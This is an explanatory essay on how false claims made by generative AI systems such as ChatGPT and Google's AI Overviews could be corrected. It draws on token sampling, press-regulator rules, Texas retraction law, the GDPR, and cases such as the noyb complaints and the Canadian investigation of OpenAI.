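# Correcting False Claims Made by Generative AI Systems

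## How a generated answer differs from a published one

Correcting a false claim made by a generative AI system involves stopping the system from repeating it, telling the people who received it, and leaving a public record of the error. Newspapers have long done the same with their own mistakes. These systems are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the summaries that search engines place above their results, such as Google's AI Overviews. Google says more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites that figure as the reason for studying them.

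Every reader of a newspaper article gets the same words, but an AI system composes a new answer each time someone asks a question. A false claim can therefore appear in one answer, be missing from the next and return a week later in different words. The provider is the company that runs the system and can change its output, the subject is the person or organisation that a false claim is about, and a recipient is a user who gets the claim in an answer.

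Suppose that over 90 days, 3,000 people each have one conversation with an AI assistant about a roofing firm. They ask whether it is reliable, what it charges, and whether anyone has complained. Some receive an answer containing the false claim that the firm was prosecuted for fraud. Finding out how many would require testing the assistant and examining whatever conversations the provider has stored.

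### From question to answer

The assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The parameters contain no sentence about the roofing firm that an engineer could find and delete. Given some text, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

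The model usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose an answer so far reads "In 2023 the firm was" and the only possible next words are "licensed", with a score of 4, and "prosecuted", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "prosecuted" comes up about 4.7% of the time, or one answer in 21. At 0.5, it comes up in about one answer in 400. The rest of the answer builds on whichever word is drawn. After "prosecuted", the likely next words are "for" and the name of an offence, then perhaps a court and a fine, and the result reads as smoothly as the true version.

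The same input often produces different text, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding occasionally changes which one the software picks.

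When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though generation was slower. A provider could therefore remove the randomness if it accepted slower generation. The answer still would not be fixed, because the model's input differs between users even when they ask the same question.

The question is only part of that input. It comes after the provider's instructions, which users normally never see and which cover matters such as tone, length, forbidden topics and when to search the web. Providers revise these instructions and replace models without any change that users would notice on the screen.

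Many answers also depend on retrieval, the step in which a system fetches documents and writes its answer from them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT turns the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to a search company, and may send narrower ones depending on the results. It can use the user's approximate location and saved memories to write these queries, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Two people who ask whether the roofing firm is any good could therefore get answers written from different pages.

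A generated answer can also draw directly on the user's past chats and personal data. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, describes a background process that condenses a user's past chats into notes for later conversations. Google lets users of AI Mode, its conversational search, choose to have answers tailored with data from their Gmail and Google Photos.

### How much the answers vary

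Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and many queries came up again on later days. When two successive runs of a query on different days both produced an AI Overview, the texts matched exactly in 0.06% of pairs, and the sets of cited pages in 0.24%. Some of this variation reflects changing news, since about half the searches concerned sport. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting AI Overviews for 100 queries twice at the same moment. On average, 66% of the sources returned by either run appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary search results and 46% for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Trivial edits to a query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", made the overviews' sources diverge further.

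A generated answer can change its wording without changing its claims. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared overviews on pregnancy and baby care across five American cities in 2024. The wording commonly changed even between identical searches, but the content did not differ significantly between cities. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that answers to identical queries often drew on substantially different sources but used similar language.

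Multiple-choice questions show more clearly whether the substance of an answer has changed, because a different choice can't be a mere rewording. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) put such questions to chatbots repeatedly. On one set about social bias, answers in the chat interface were inconsistent 14.7% of the time without web search and 21.2% of the time with it.

Both findings make the false claim harder for the roofing firm to find. The claim may persist through many rewordings, so the firm can't rely on searching for one sentence. It may also be missing from the answer the owner gets when she checks.

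Her answer may also differ from her customers' because she has a different history with the assistant. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from the same models run without memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without memory and 35% of the time in the users' accounts. The models are now old, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory because a chat product also adds the provider's instructions. But it suggests that a check run on a blank account can miss a good deal of what real users get.

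A model that tailors its answers to each user, as it should for recommendations, can also get facts wrong as a result. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under several personalisation methods, a model gave wrong answers to some questions when it had the user's past chats, though it answered them correctly without them. In a simulation where small models played the learners, those taught by a personalised model ended up with factual accuracy 10.5% lower on average than those taught by a standard one. All of these experiments used fairly small open models, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants is unknown.

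### Where a false claim comes from

The fraud claim could have come about in three ways, and each calls for a repair in a different place.

The model may have invented a false claim. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes such errors to the model's basic mechanism, which generates likely continuations from statistical patterns in its training data without separately assessing whether they are true. If roofers and fraud often occur together in the text it was trained on, a model could say the roofing firm was prosecuted even though no page mentions a prosecution, and there would be no outside source to correct.

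The system may also have taken the claim from a source, by copying or misreading it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* records a clear case of copying. Hours before the boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, named him as the winner. When the system misreads a source, the source itself can be accurate. People who searched for a German publisher, Verlagshaus24, together with the word "scam" got an overview describing the company as known for dubious practices. A Munich court found that the system had confused it with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. If a local newspaper accurately reports the prosecution of one roofer and the assistant attributes it to another with a similar name,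 the newspaper has nothing to correct.

Finally, the claim may once have been official. Suppose a court clerk types the wrong company number, the public register lists the roofing firm as a defendant, and the court fixes the entry a week later. An answer based on the old entry accurately reported the best source available. But old versions remain in model parameters set before the change and in stored copies of web pages. OpenAI sells organisations a form of search that works only from such copies, and its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not show when the copy dates from. It advises against using the feature where a customer needs proof that a source was current.

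These origins are hard to tell apart from the outside, and the citations under an answer don't settle it, because a claim may not come from the source cited for it. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an AI Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

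To estimate how common the mismatch is, Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to check each against the cited pages. No cited page mentioned the claim in 6.98% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.66%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.39%, for a total of 11.0% unsupported. The true figure could be as low as about 5.3%, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which might have supported some of the claims. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, and a claim that matches its source exactly can still be false if the source is a joke.

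### The three jobs of a correction

Newspaper corrections rely on a fixed text with a roughly known readership, and a generated answer has neither. When a newspaper prints a correction, it amends the online article and its reporters stop reusing the error. The correction also reaches people who were misled, because many of Tuesday's readers will read Wednesday's paper. The subject of the error can show the dated notice to a bank or a customer years later. None of this works perfectly, and plenty of readers never see the notice.

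Deleting one answer has no effect on the next, because the system does not reuse the deleted text. Keene's amended complaint, which Google had not answered when Bot Mutiny reported on it in October 2026, alleges a series of similar false claims. The claim of a life sentence, credited to Wikipedia, was followed by a claim that he had been sentenced to life for murdering three women. In June 2026, the claim was that he was serving that sentence in Butner, North Carolina. He says the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. Personalisation also makes the provider's job harder, because an engineer who repeats the question from a clean account may see nothing wrong while users with other histories still get the claim.

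Reaching the people who were misled is no easier. Each of the 3,000 people in the roofing example asked once. If the provider repairs the system on day 91, the accurate answer goes to whoever asks next, and the people who got the false one have no reason to ask again. They also have no shared front page where they would all see a correction. For some of them, the assistant's memory might even preserve the claim, if its notes on an earlier chat say that the user ruled out a roofer because of a fraud case.

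A correction notice has to be attached to something, but a generated answer has no public address or edition date, and nobody can consult the version that a particular customer saw. The firm's owner may have a screenshot from that customer, but when the provider runs the same question, it gets a different text. After a repair, the new answer contains no trace of the old one, so someone who has heard the rumour and asks about it won't learn where it started.

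### What stays behind

The system may never write the same answer twice, but copies of old answers survive. According to OpenAI's help pages, a ChatGPT response stays in the user's chat history until the user deletes it, and deleting a chat does not necessarily remove a memory saved from it. Users also take screenshots and paste passages into emails, reviews and neighbourhood forums. Some chatbots let them share a link to a stored copy of a conversation.

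Repairing the model does not change existing copies of its answers. Copies on public pages can cause further harm because the assistant may retrieve them. For example, if someone pastes an invented fraud claim into a forum post, the assistant can find and cite that page, which makes the claim appear to have a source.

### Subject and recipient

Something close to the roofing case happened to Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling their contracts. According to the company's complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the firm had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the firm. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) recounts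 that the firm's executives tried Google's tools for correcting such errors without success, then sued.

Wolf River is the subject of the claim. It needs the claim to stop and a public statement that it was false, and it may want compensation for the lost contracts. The customers who cancelled are recipients, and they were also wronged, because they gave up a contractor they had chosen over a false claim. It would help them to hear the truth while they can still act on it. A homeowner with a leaking roof may sign with someone else within days.

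Stopping the system from repeating the fraud claim doesn't inform the homeowners who have already read it, and the provider could write to all of them while the system still repeats the claim to the next person who asks. The roofing firm knows the claim is false but doesn't know who received it, and the homeowners who read it have no reason to doubt it.

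## What press regulators and retraction laws require of a correction

Readers who believe a false newspaper story may have no reason to doubt it, so press regulators and lawmakers have written rules on when a publisher must correct an error and where the correction must appear. The British press code and the retraction statutes of some American states set out these duties in detail. Their drafters were thinking of printed pages and, later, web pages.

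### The accuracy clause

In the UK, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints about most national newspapers and many other titles. Their publishers have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, written by a committee of editors and lay people. Clause 1 of the current Code (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026) requires the press to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information. If a publication prints a significant inaccuracy, it "must be corrected, promptly and with due prominence", and the publication must also apologise where appropriate.

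The Code does not define "significant". IPSO judges each error in context, as its *A question of accuracy* explains, and people can disagree sharply about the result. A few days before the Brexit referendum in 2016, the Daily Mail ran a front-page story claiming that migrants who had arrived in the back of a lorry were "from Europe". They were from the Middle East. IPSO did not require a front-page correction because it considered that the error in the headline had little effect on the article's overall meaning. Dagoula, Katsirea and Harrison (2025), in *The Independent Press Standards Organisation and accuracy*, call that reasoning implausible. Voters were about to decide on free movement within Europe, so for many of them the migrants' origin was the point of the story.

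"Promptly" has no fixed number of days either. A newspaper normally gets 28 days to settle a complaint before IPSO begins to investigate. Dagoula and colleagues checked how long four national papers took to print corrections in 2016. The Times ran about 85% of its corrections within a week, while half of The Sun's took more than 28 days. The Sun's slowest corrections mostly concerned false allegations that could damage someone's reputation, and lawyers tend to get involved in such cases. The paper took 172 days, for instance, to withdraw a false story about a celebrity's behaviour on a flight.

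The editor first decides whether an error is significant and where to correct it. If the complainant is not satisfied, IPSO's Complaints Committee can overrule the editor. When it upholds a complaint, it can order a correction or an adjudication, a longer ruling that explains what the publication did wrong. IPSO's guidance is not binding, but IPSO has the final say on what the Code means, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*.

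### Where a correction has to go

Due prominence means placing a correction where people are fairly likely to see it. IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) stresses that this does not mean equal prominence with the original. To decide what is due, IPSO's committee considers how serious the error was, where it appeared, how much of the article it took up, what consequences it had and what the publisher has already done about it. A correction usually belongs on the same page as the original or further forward. An established corrections column also gives due prominence, even if it is further back, because regular readers know where to find it.

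The Press and Journal, a Scottish daily, did not qualify for that exception. It had made a significant error on page 3 and offered a correction on page 5 or 6, where it usually printed corrections. IPSO ruled that a notice moving between two pages was not an established column. It required the paper to print the correction on page 3 or earlier and to publish it on its homepage. The paper later set up a signposted corrections column.

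Newspapers use their front pages to attract readers, so IPSO is reluctant to fill them with corrections. Metro, a free newspaper, wrongly reported on its front page that deaths from illness at home had risen during the Covid-19 pandemic. It offered a correction on page 2, but IPSO required it to publish the full adjudication there and refer to it on the front page. When the magazine Woman's Own put inaccurate claims about the television presenter Denise Welch on its cover, IPSO accepted the wording of its apology but ruled that printing it only on page 3 was not enough. IPSO also required a reference to the apology on the cover, in type as large as the sub-headline on the original story.

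Inforrm (2018), a media law blog, describes the usual front-page reference to an IPSO ruling as a small strip at the foot of the page that directs readers to page 2 without stating the error or the correct facts. Someone who saw the original headline on a newsstand would learn only that IPSO had ruled on something.

Impress, a rival regulator with far fewer members, many of them online publications, has a stricter code that normally requires "equal prominence" for corrections. Its guidance allows exceptions for trivial errors and for days when editors need the front page for pressing news, so the two regulators may reach the same result in many cases. But under Impress's rule, an editor needs a reason to make the correction less visible than the error, whereas IPSO weighs the complainant's need for redress against the editor's freedom of expression. Dagoula and colleagues argue that in practice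 IPSO's approach favours the editor.

A publisher that deletes an error online may still have to publish a correction. Deletion does not inform people who have already read the error. Press Gazette, a trade publication, had already removed a disputed claim about a man from one of its articles when IPSO ordered it to print a correction. In another case, reported by HoldtheFrontPage, a newspaper had deleted inaccurate social media posts and argued that correcting them on the same platforms would be disproportionate. IPSO first accepted the newspaper's other corrections as sufficient, but after a review sent the case back, it ruled that a significant inaccuracy in the text of a post needs a correction on the same medium.

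In May 2025, the Telegraph's website published an article about a family earning £345,000 a year who could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Readers doubted that the family existed, and the Telegraph removed the article after seven hours. Twenty-four days after publication, it apologised, acknowledging that the photographs were stock images and that it had been unable to verify the details. It linked to the apology from its homepage for 24 hours. IPSO's committee found this inadequate in *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026). The Telegraph had corrected the record on the photographs, but it couldn't correct the rest of the article because it didn't know which details were true. IPSO therefore ordered it to publish an adjudication, to link to it from the top half of the homepage for 24 hours, and to add a link to the earlier apology.

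### Printing the subject's own version

Under the press laws of the German states, a person or organisation affected by a factual claim in a newspaper can require the newspaper to print a counter-statement, called a *Gegendarstellung*. The newspaper prints the complainant's version of the facts without conceding that its own was wrong. The remedy is quick because nobody has to decide who is right before the counter-statement appears. However, it leaves readers with two conflicting accounts, and complainants can sometimes use it against an accurate story.

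Clause 1 of the British Code is a weaker equivalent. It gives people a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies "when reasonably called for", so they must first establish an inaccuracy.

The counter-statement would help the roofing firm because the provider could show the firm's denial beside any answer that mentions a prosecution, even before checking the court records. But a firm that really had been prosecuted could demand the same, so the denials would not help a homeowner tell which firm had been prosecuted.

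### Retraction statutes and the same audience

American retraction statutes change what each side can win or lose in a defamation suit, a claim for damages over a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The first date from 1882, and 31 states had one by the time Texas passed its own in 2013 (Prather, 2013, *Texas Adopts the Defamation Mitigation Act*). Texas based its law on the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, which the Uniform Law Commission adopted in 1993 as a model for states. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the aim was to encourage prompt and thorough corrections and settle disputes early.

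The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* protects a publisher that corrects in time from exemplary damages, which punish the publisher and are added to compensation for actual losses. The publisher loses this protection only if it acted with actual malice, which in American defamation law means that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was false. The subject of the statement can still sue for actual losses, but the publisher may use the correction as evidence of how large those losses were.

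In Texas, a person can bring a defamation suit only after requesting a correction in writing, unless the publisher has already made one. If the person sues without asking, the publisher can have the case paused until 60 days after the request arrives. A person who waits more than 90 days after learning of the publication to request a correction can't recover exemplary damages. The request must identify the false statement precisely and, as far as the person knows, when and where it appeared. These rules cover companies as well as individuals.

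The publisher then has 30 days to make the correction. Within that time, it may instead ask the subject for evidence that the statement is false. The subject has 30 days to provide the evidence, after which the publisher has another 30 days to make the correction. If both use all the time allowed, the correction can take 90 days and still count as prompt.

Texas also accepts several kinds of correction. The publisher can admit the error, or disclaim a defamatory meaning that readers inferred but the text did not state. If it was repeating someone else's statement, it can name that person and say it did not intend to vouch for the statement. It can also print the subject's own account, which is similar to the German counter-statement.

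The rule on placement is the most useful part of the statute for AI systems. The publisher must publish the correction in the same manner and medium as the original or, if it can't, in a way "reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience". An earlier text of the bill from the Texas Legislature contained only the audience test. Unlike IPSO's approach, which starts from the page where the error appeared, this test starts from the people who read it.

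The law then lists ways to meet the test without proving who read what. A publisher can print the correction in a later issue of the same newspaper. If the publication no longer exists, a notice in the region's largest general newspaper is enough. For something published on the internet, the publisher can append the correction to the original.

A newspaper can meet the legal test by printing a correction in a later issue, which is reasonable because many of the same people will buy that issue. An online publisher can meet it by adding a note to the original page, but someone who read the page on Monday and never goes back won't see a note added on Friday, so the note mostly reaches new readers. It also doesn't correct copies elsewhere, and the Texas Legislature excluded anyone who republished the statement from the protection that a correction gives.

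### How often newspapers correct their errors

Newspapers leave most of their errors uncorrected. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, examined locally written stories from ten American dailies. According to Slate, his team collected 3,600 stories and asked a source named in each story, who had first-hand knowledge of it, to list any factual errors. About 69% replied, and they found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, slightly under 2%.

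A newspaper can't correct an error it doesn't know about, so the correction rate among sources who complained is more telling. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that 130 sources said they had told the newspaper about an inaccuracy, and four of them (3%) got a published correction, which is barely above the overall rate.

Most of the errors Maier counted were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Maier also relied on sources to identify the errors, and sources can be mistaken. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites earlier research in which reporters often insisted that the stories their sources disputed were accurate. But even if the newspapers were right to reject nine complaints in ten, they should have printed 13 corrections, and they printed four. These objections therefore do not easily explain the low correction rate, though the data are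 about twenty years old.

More recent studies measure how quickly newspapers correct errors, or how many corrections they print, rather than the share of errors they correct. In *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, Haslam, Harshman and Prasad (2024) looked at 486 corrected articles on Covid-19 and found that the median correction came one day after publication. Because they sampled only corrected articles, their study can't show how many errors the newspaper missed or left alone. For the share of errors that newspapers correct, they still cite an estimate of 2%.

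The number of corrections a news outlet publishes is a poor guide to the number of errors it makes. In 2016 The Times printed 294 corrections and The Sun 33, but The Times probably did not make nine times as many mistakes. A newspaper that invites complaints and takes them seriously will print more corrections. When America's National Public Radio began looking harder for its mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports.

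An AI provider that relies on complaints will probably miss a larger share of errors than newspapers do. Only about one in ten of the sources who spotted a newspaper error reported it. Some thought complaining was pointless, and others feared retaliation from the newspaper. Those sources could at least read the story, whereas the roofing firm can't read its customers' conversations and may hear of the fraud claim only when someone mentions it.

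### The missing editor

Press codes are written for publications where an editor chooses what to publish. A newspaper editor could have read the sentence about the roofer, asked for evidence and removed it, so the duty to correct can seem to follow from the decision to publish. No employee of an AI provider reads an answer before the customer does.

Since 2025, press regulators have said that people should remain in charge when publishers use AI. Steigenberger, IPSO's standards policy officer, writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Code applies whatever tools a publisher uses, and that the publisher is always responsible for what it publishes. The law firm Wiggin quotes an IPSO newsletter from around the time of the 2026 consultation on revising the Code: "people not technology should make the final decisions". In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025),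 Impress also addresses the use of AI in producing news, and stresses that readers should be able to tell such material from human work. This guidance concerns newsrooms that use AI, rather than chatbots that answer the public directly.

In one such newsroom case, the correction did not depend on whether AI had caused the error. In August 2024 the Hull Daily Mail told homeowners that they could be fined up to £500 under the "Street Naming and Numbering Regulation 1999", a law that does not exist. A reader complained to IPSO and said he believed AI had written the article. The newspaper replied that it had found the information online. HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional daily website posted guide to non-existent property law* describes how the newspaper first amended the text and added a correction at the foot, then agreed to remove the article and the copies on its sister titles. IPSO mediated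 the settlement without deciding whether the newspaper had breached the Code.

IPSO has since received complaints, apparently written by AI, that cite nonexistent clauses of the Editors' Code or credit IPSO with powers it doesn't have.

The objection that AI output has no editor applies most strongly to the duty to take care before publication. A provider can test its system, but it can't check each sentence as an editor can. The duty to correct begins later, and the Code treats it separately. In the Telegraph case, IPSO found that the paper breached the Code once by failing to check the claim before publication and again by correcting it inadequately. IPSO has even ordered a front-page notice where there was no article to correct, after a Halifax Courier reporter failed to protect a confidential source, who then lost her job. Once the roofing firm has sent the provider proof that nobody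 prosecuted it, people at the provider can decide whether to change the system, so leaving it as it is would be their choice.

### Applying the tests to a generated answer

The test of significance also applies to AI answers. It covers a false claim that the firm was prosecuted for fraud, but usually not a wrong founding date. Because an AI answer responds to one person's question, a small error can be serious. A newspaper profile that gave the wrong hours for the firm's emergency line might not need a correction, but the same error would be serious in an answer to a homeowner who had water coming through the ceiling and asked only for those hours.

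Corrections to chatbot claims should also be prompt, but the press timetables are too slow for many uses of a chatbot. The 90 days that Texas law can allow would cover the entire period in the invented example, and many homeowners would have hired a roofer long before then. A reasonable deadline would depend on how soon people are likely to act on the claim, and would run from when the provider has good evidence that the claim is false.

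IPSO's criteria for where a correction should appear don't work for generated answers. They include the page on which the error appeared and how much of the article it occupied, and a generated answer has no page. The provider could put a notice on the assistant's home screen, but nearly everyone who saw it would be learning of the firm for the first time from a notice that mentioned fraud.

The Texas internet rule fits better where the assistant keeps a chat history. The provider could append a correction to the stored answer in each recipient's account. That would help people who reopened the conversation, but someone who got a quick answer about a roofer three weeks ago has little reason to do so, so the provider would also need to send an alert.

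The audience test still applies when a claim was not published on a page, because the test depends on who sees the correction. For a generated claim, "substantially the same audience" means the people who received the claim. Accurate answers to later customers, however many, fail the test because most of those customers never received the claim.

A newspaper can rarely tell who read page 3, but a provider that has kept the conversations may be able to identify the accounts that received the claim and write only to them. Without the conversations, the provider would still need to know who had asked in order to write to all 3,000 people, and doing so would tell some of them about a fraud allegation they had never seen.

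## Which false AI claims the law already obliges providers to correct

Data protection law lets people require companies to correct false information about them, and defamation law lets the subject of a damaging falsehood sue. Both are more relevant to AI providers than press codes, which bind only the publishers that have signed up to them, or retraction statutes, which mostly limit what a publisher can lose in court. Since 2023, regulators and judges in Europe and North America have been working out how data protection and defamation law apply to a system that writes a new answer each time.

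### Accuracy, rectification and the duty to tell recipients

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company must keep the personal data it uses accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data. Article 16 gives a person the right to have the company correct a false statement about her without undue delay. Under Article 15, she can also ask what data the company holds about her and where they came from.

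Article 19 requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the company must also tell her who those recipients are.

These rights belong to people, so a roofing firm that is a limited company can't use them. Its owner can if the answer names her, and so can a roofer who trades under his own name.

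It is unsettled whether chatbot users are recipients under the GDPR. Article 4 defines a recipient as any person or organisation to whom a company discloses personal data. Familiar examples are a lender that receives a credit file or a company that buys a mailing list, but the wording also covers a homeowner who reads a chatbot's false claim about a named roofer. A provider could object that the homeowner asked for the answer for her own private purposes, and that the GDPR exempts purely personal activity.

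OpenAI made a similar argument in Canada, telling privacy regulators that the law does not apply to answers people generate for personal or domestic use. The federal regulator and three provincial ones rejected this argument in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). They wrote that the exemption protects individuals and that a company running a commercial service can't rely on it. They also treated an answer that contains personal information as a disclosure by OpenAI. Their reasoning would fit the GDPR, whose exemption also covers only individuals, although their findings have no legal force in Europe.

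Most cases would then depend on the exception for disproportionate effort. A company that sent a false credit record to four lenders can easily write to all of them, but an AI provider may have given a false claim to thousands of people, some of whom used the service without an account and can't be reached. Whether the effort is disproportionate should also depend on the harm. Few people would expect a provider to message every user who was told the wrong birthday for someone, but sending a few hundred messages to correct a claim about an invented fraud prosecution would take a large company very little effort.

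A provider might also argue that the duty to notify recipients never arises. Article 19 applies once a company has rectified, erased or restricted the data, and AI companies often say they can only block an answer. If blocking counts as none of these, a provider that only blocks an answer would have less to report than one that corrects the data. The subject's right to know who the recipients were would also be awkward to honour, because a roofer who used it would learn which of his neighbours had asked an assistant about him.

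### The two noyb complaints

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, could not get ChatGPT to give his correct date of birth. In April 2024 noyb, the privacy group he founded, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

OpenAI refused the complainant's request to rectify or erase the false date, saying that it could not correct the data. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. It also failed to tell him where the false date had come from. A private person might gladly accept a full block, but someone whose work is public would have to choose between a wrong answer and no answer.

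The second complaint, which noyb filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerns a much worse claim. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

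noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that by then ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked who somebody was, and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group still asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, retrain the model to eliminate such results, and pay a fine. It argued that the false information might remain inside the system, where Holmen could not check for it.

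As far as the complaint shows, only Holmen saw the story. If so, OpenAI would have nobody to notify under Article 19, though only OpenAI could find out whether anyone else, such as a neighbour or an employer, had asked about him.

### Whether there is anything in the model to correct

OpenAI and noyb disagree about what a model contains. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models hold no copies of the information they learned from. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters, each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, and no index records which document changed which parameter. On OpenAI's account, the model generates a false birth date when asked and has no stored entry to rectify.

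noyb replies that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data the company shares. If so, a filter that hides the false date leaves the breach in place, and the only complete cure might be to retrain the whole model.

How often a false claim appears seems relevant to whether the model contains it. If a model gives the same wrong date whenever anyone asks for it, it is natural to say that the model contains that date. This is much less natural when a false claim that someone was prosecuted appears in one answer out of twenty because the model happened to sample one word instead of another. But the person concerned has a case either way, because the answer itself is information about her and the provider discloses it. The disagreement is about whether stopping users from seeing the claim is a sufficient remedy.

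A more radical objection is that an invented statement may not be personal data, in which case none of these rights apply. In the October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen says this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That test would protect the roofer in the running example, since the customers asked factual questions and got what looked like factual answers. It would presumably not protect him if a user had asked for a crime story and the model happened to give the villain his name.

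### The wait for the Irish regulator

Both of noyb's complaints moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and under the GDPR the regulator in a company's main EU country leads cross-border cases. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the Schrems complaint, then decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists no later step and still showed the case as pending 19 months after the filing. According to noyb, the Irish regulator had also taken over the Holmen complaint by June 2025, and Jansen reports that the regulator was still handling it in October 2026.

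Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been working on other questions about AI. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of five years of supervision, groups its observations on AI technologies under six headings, including transparency, children and the right to object, but none is specifically about accuracy. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, covers its recent talks with technology companies about agents and model training.

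Other European regulators have not filled the gap. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR decision about the launch of ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, but it had not published its reasons when the article appeared, and an appeal was possible. Even if upheld, the fine would not have settled much about false claims, because it concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks.

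The same article credits regulators with results they achieved without fines. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. Informal pressure like this could make a provider build a better correction process, but it wouldn't settle whether Schrems had a right to one or whether Article 19 obliges a provider to write to its users.

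### What the Canadian regulators found

Canada's regulators have examined accuracy and correction in more depth than any in Europe. They interviewed OpenAI's employees and tested ChatGPT themselves. They published their joint findings on 6 May 2026, three years after opening the investigation. The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

Federal law in Canada requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. OpenAI described its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next likely word, which would make the standard easy to meet. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. They reasoned that a few mistakes about the groom may be tolerable in a wedding speech, but a wrong answer used to assess someone's housing application can do serious harm. Users therefore need to know how accurate the answers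 are.

OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about individuals. On nine subjects that it had tested, such as history and maths, between 20% and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject. It later published results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people designed to draw out errors, on which its models averaged 41% accuracy without web access. For GPT-5, it reported much lower error rates on short biographies, 1.0% with web browsing and 3.7% without. Those biographies were of notable people, though, and a model usually has much less material to learn from about the subject of a local rumour.

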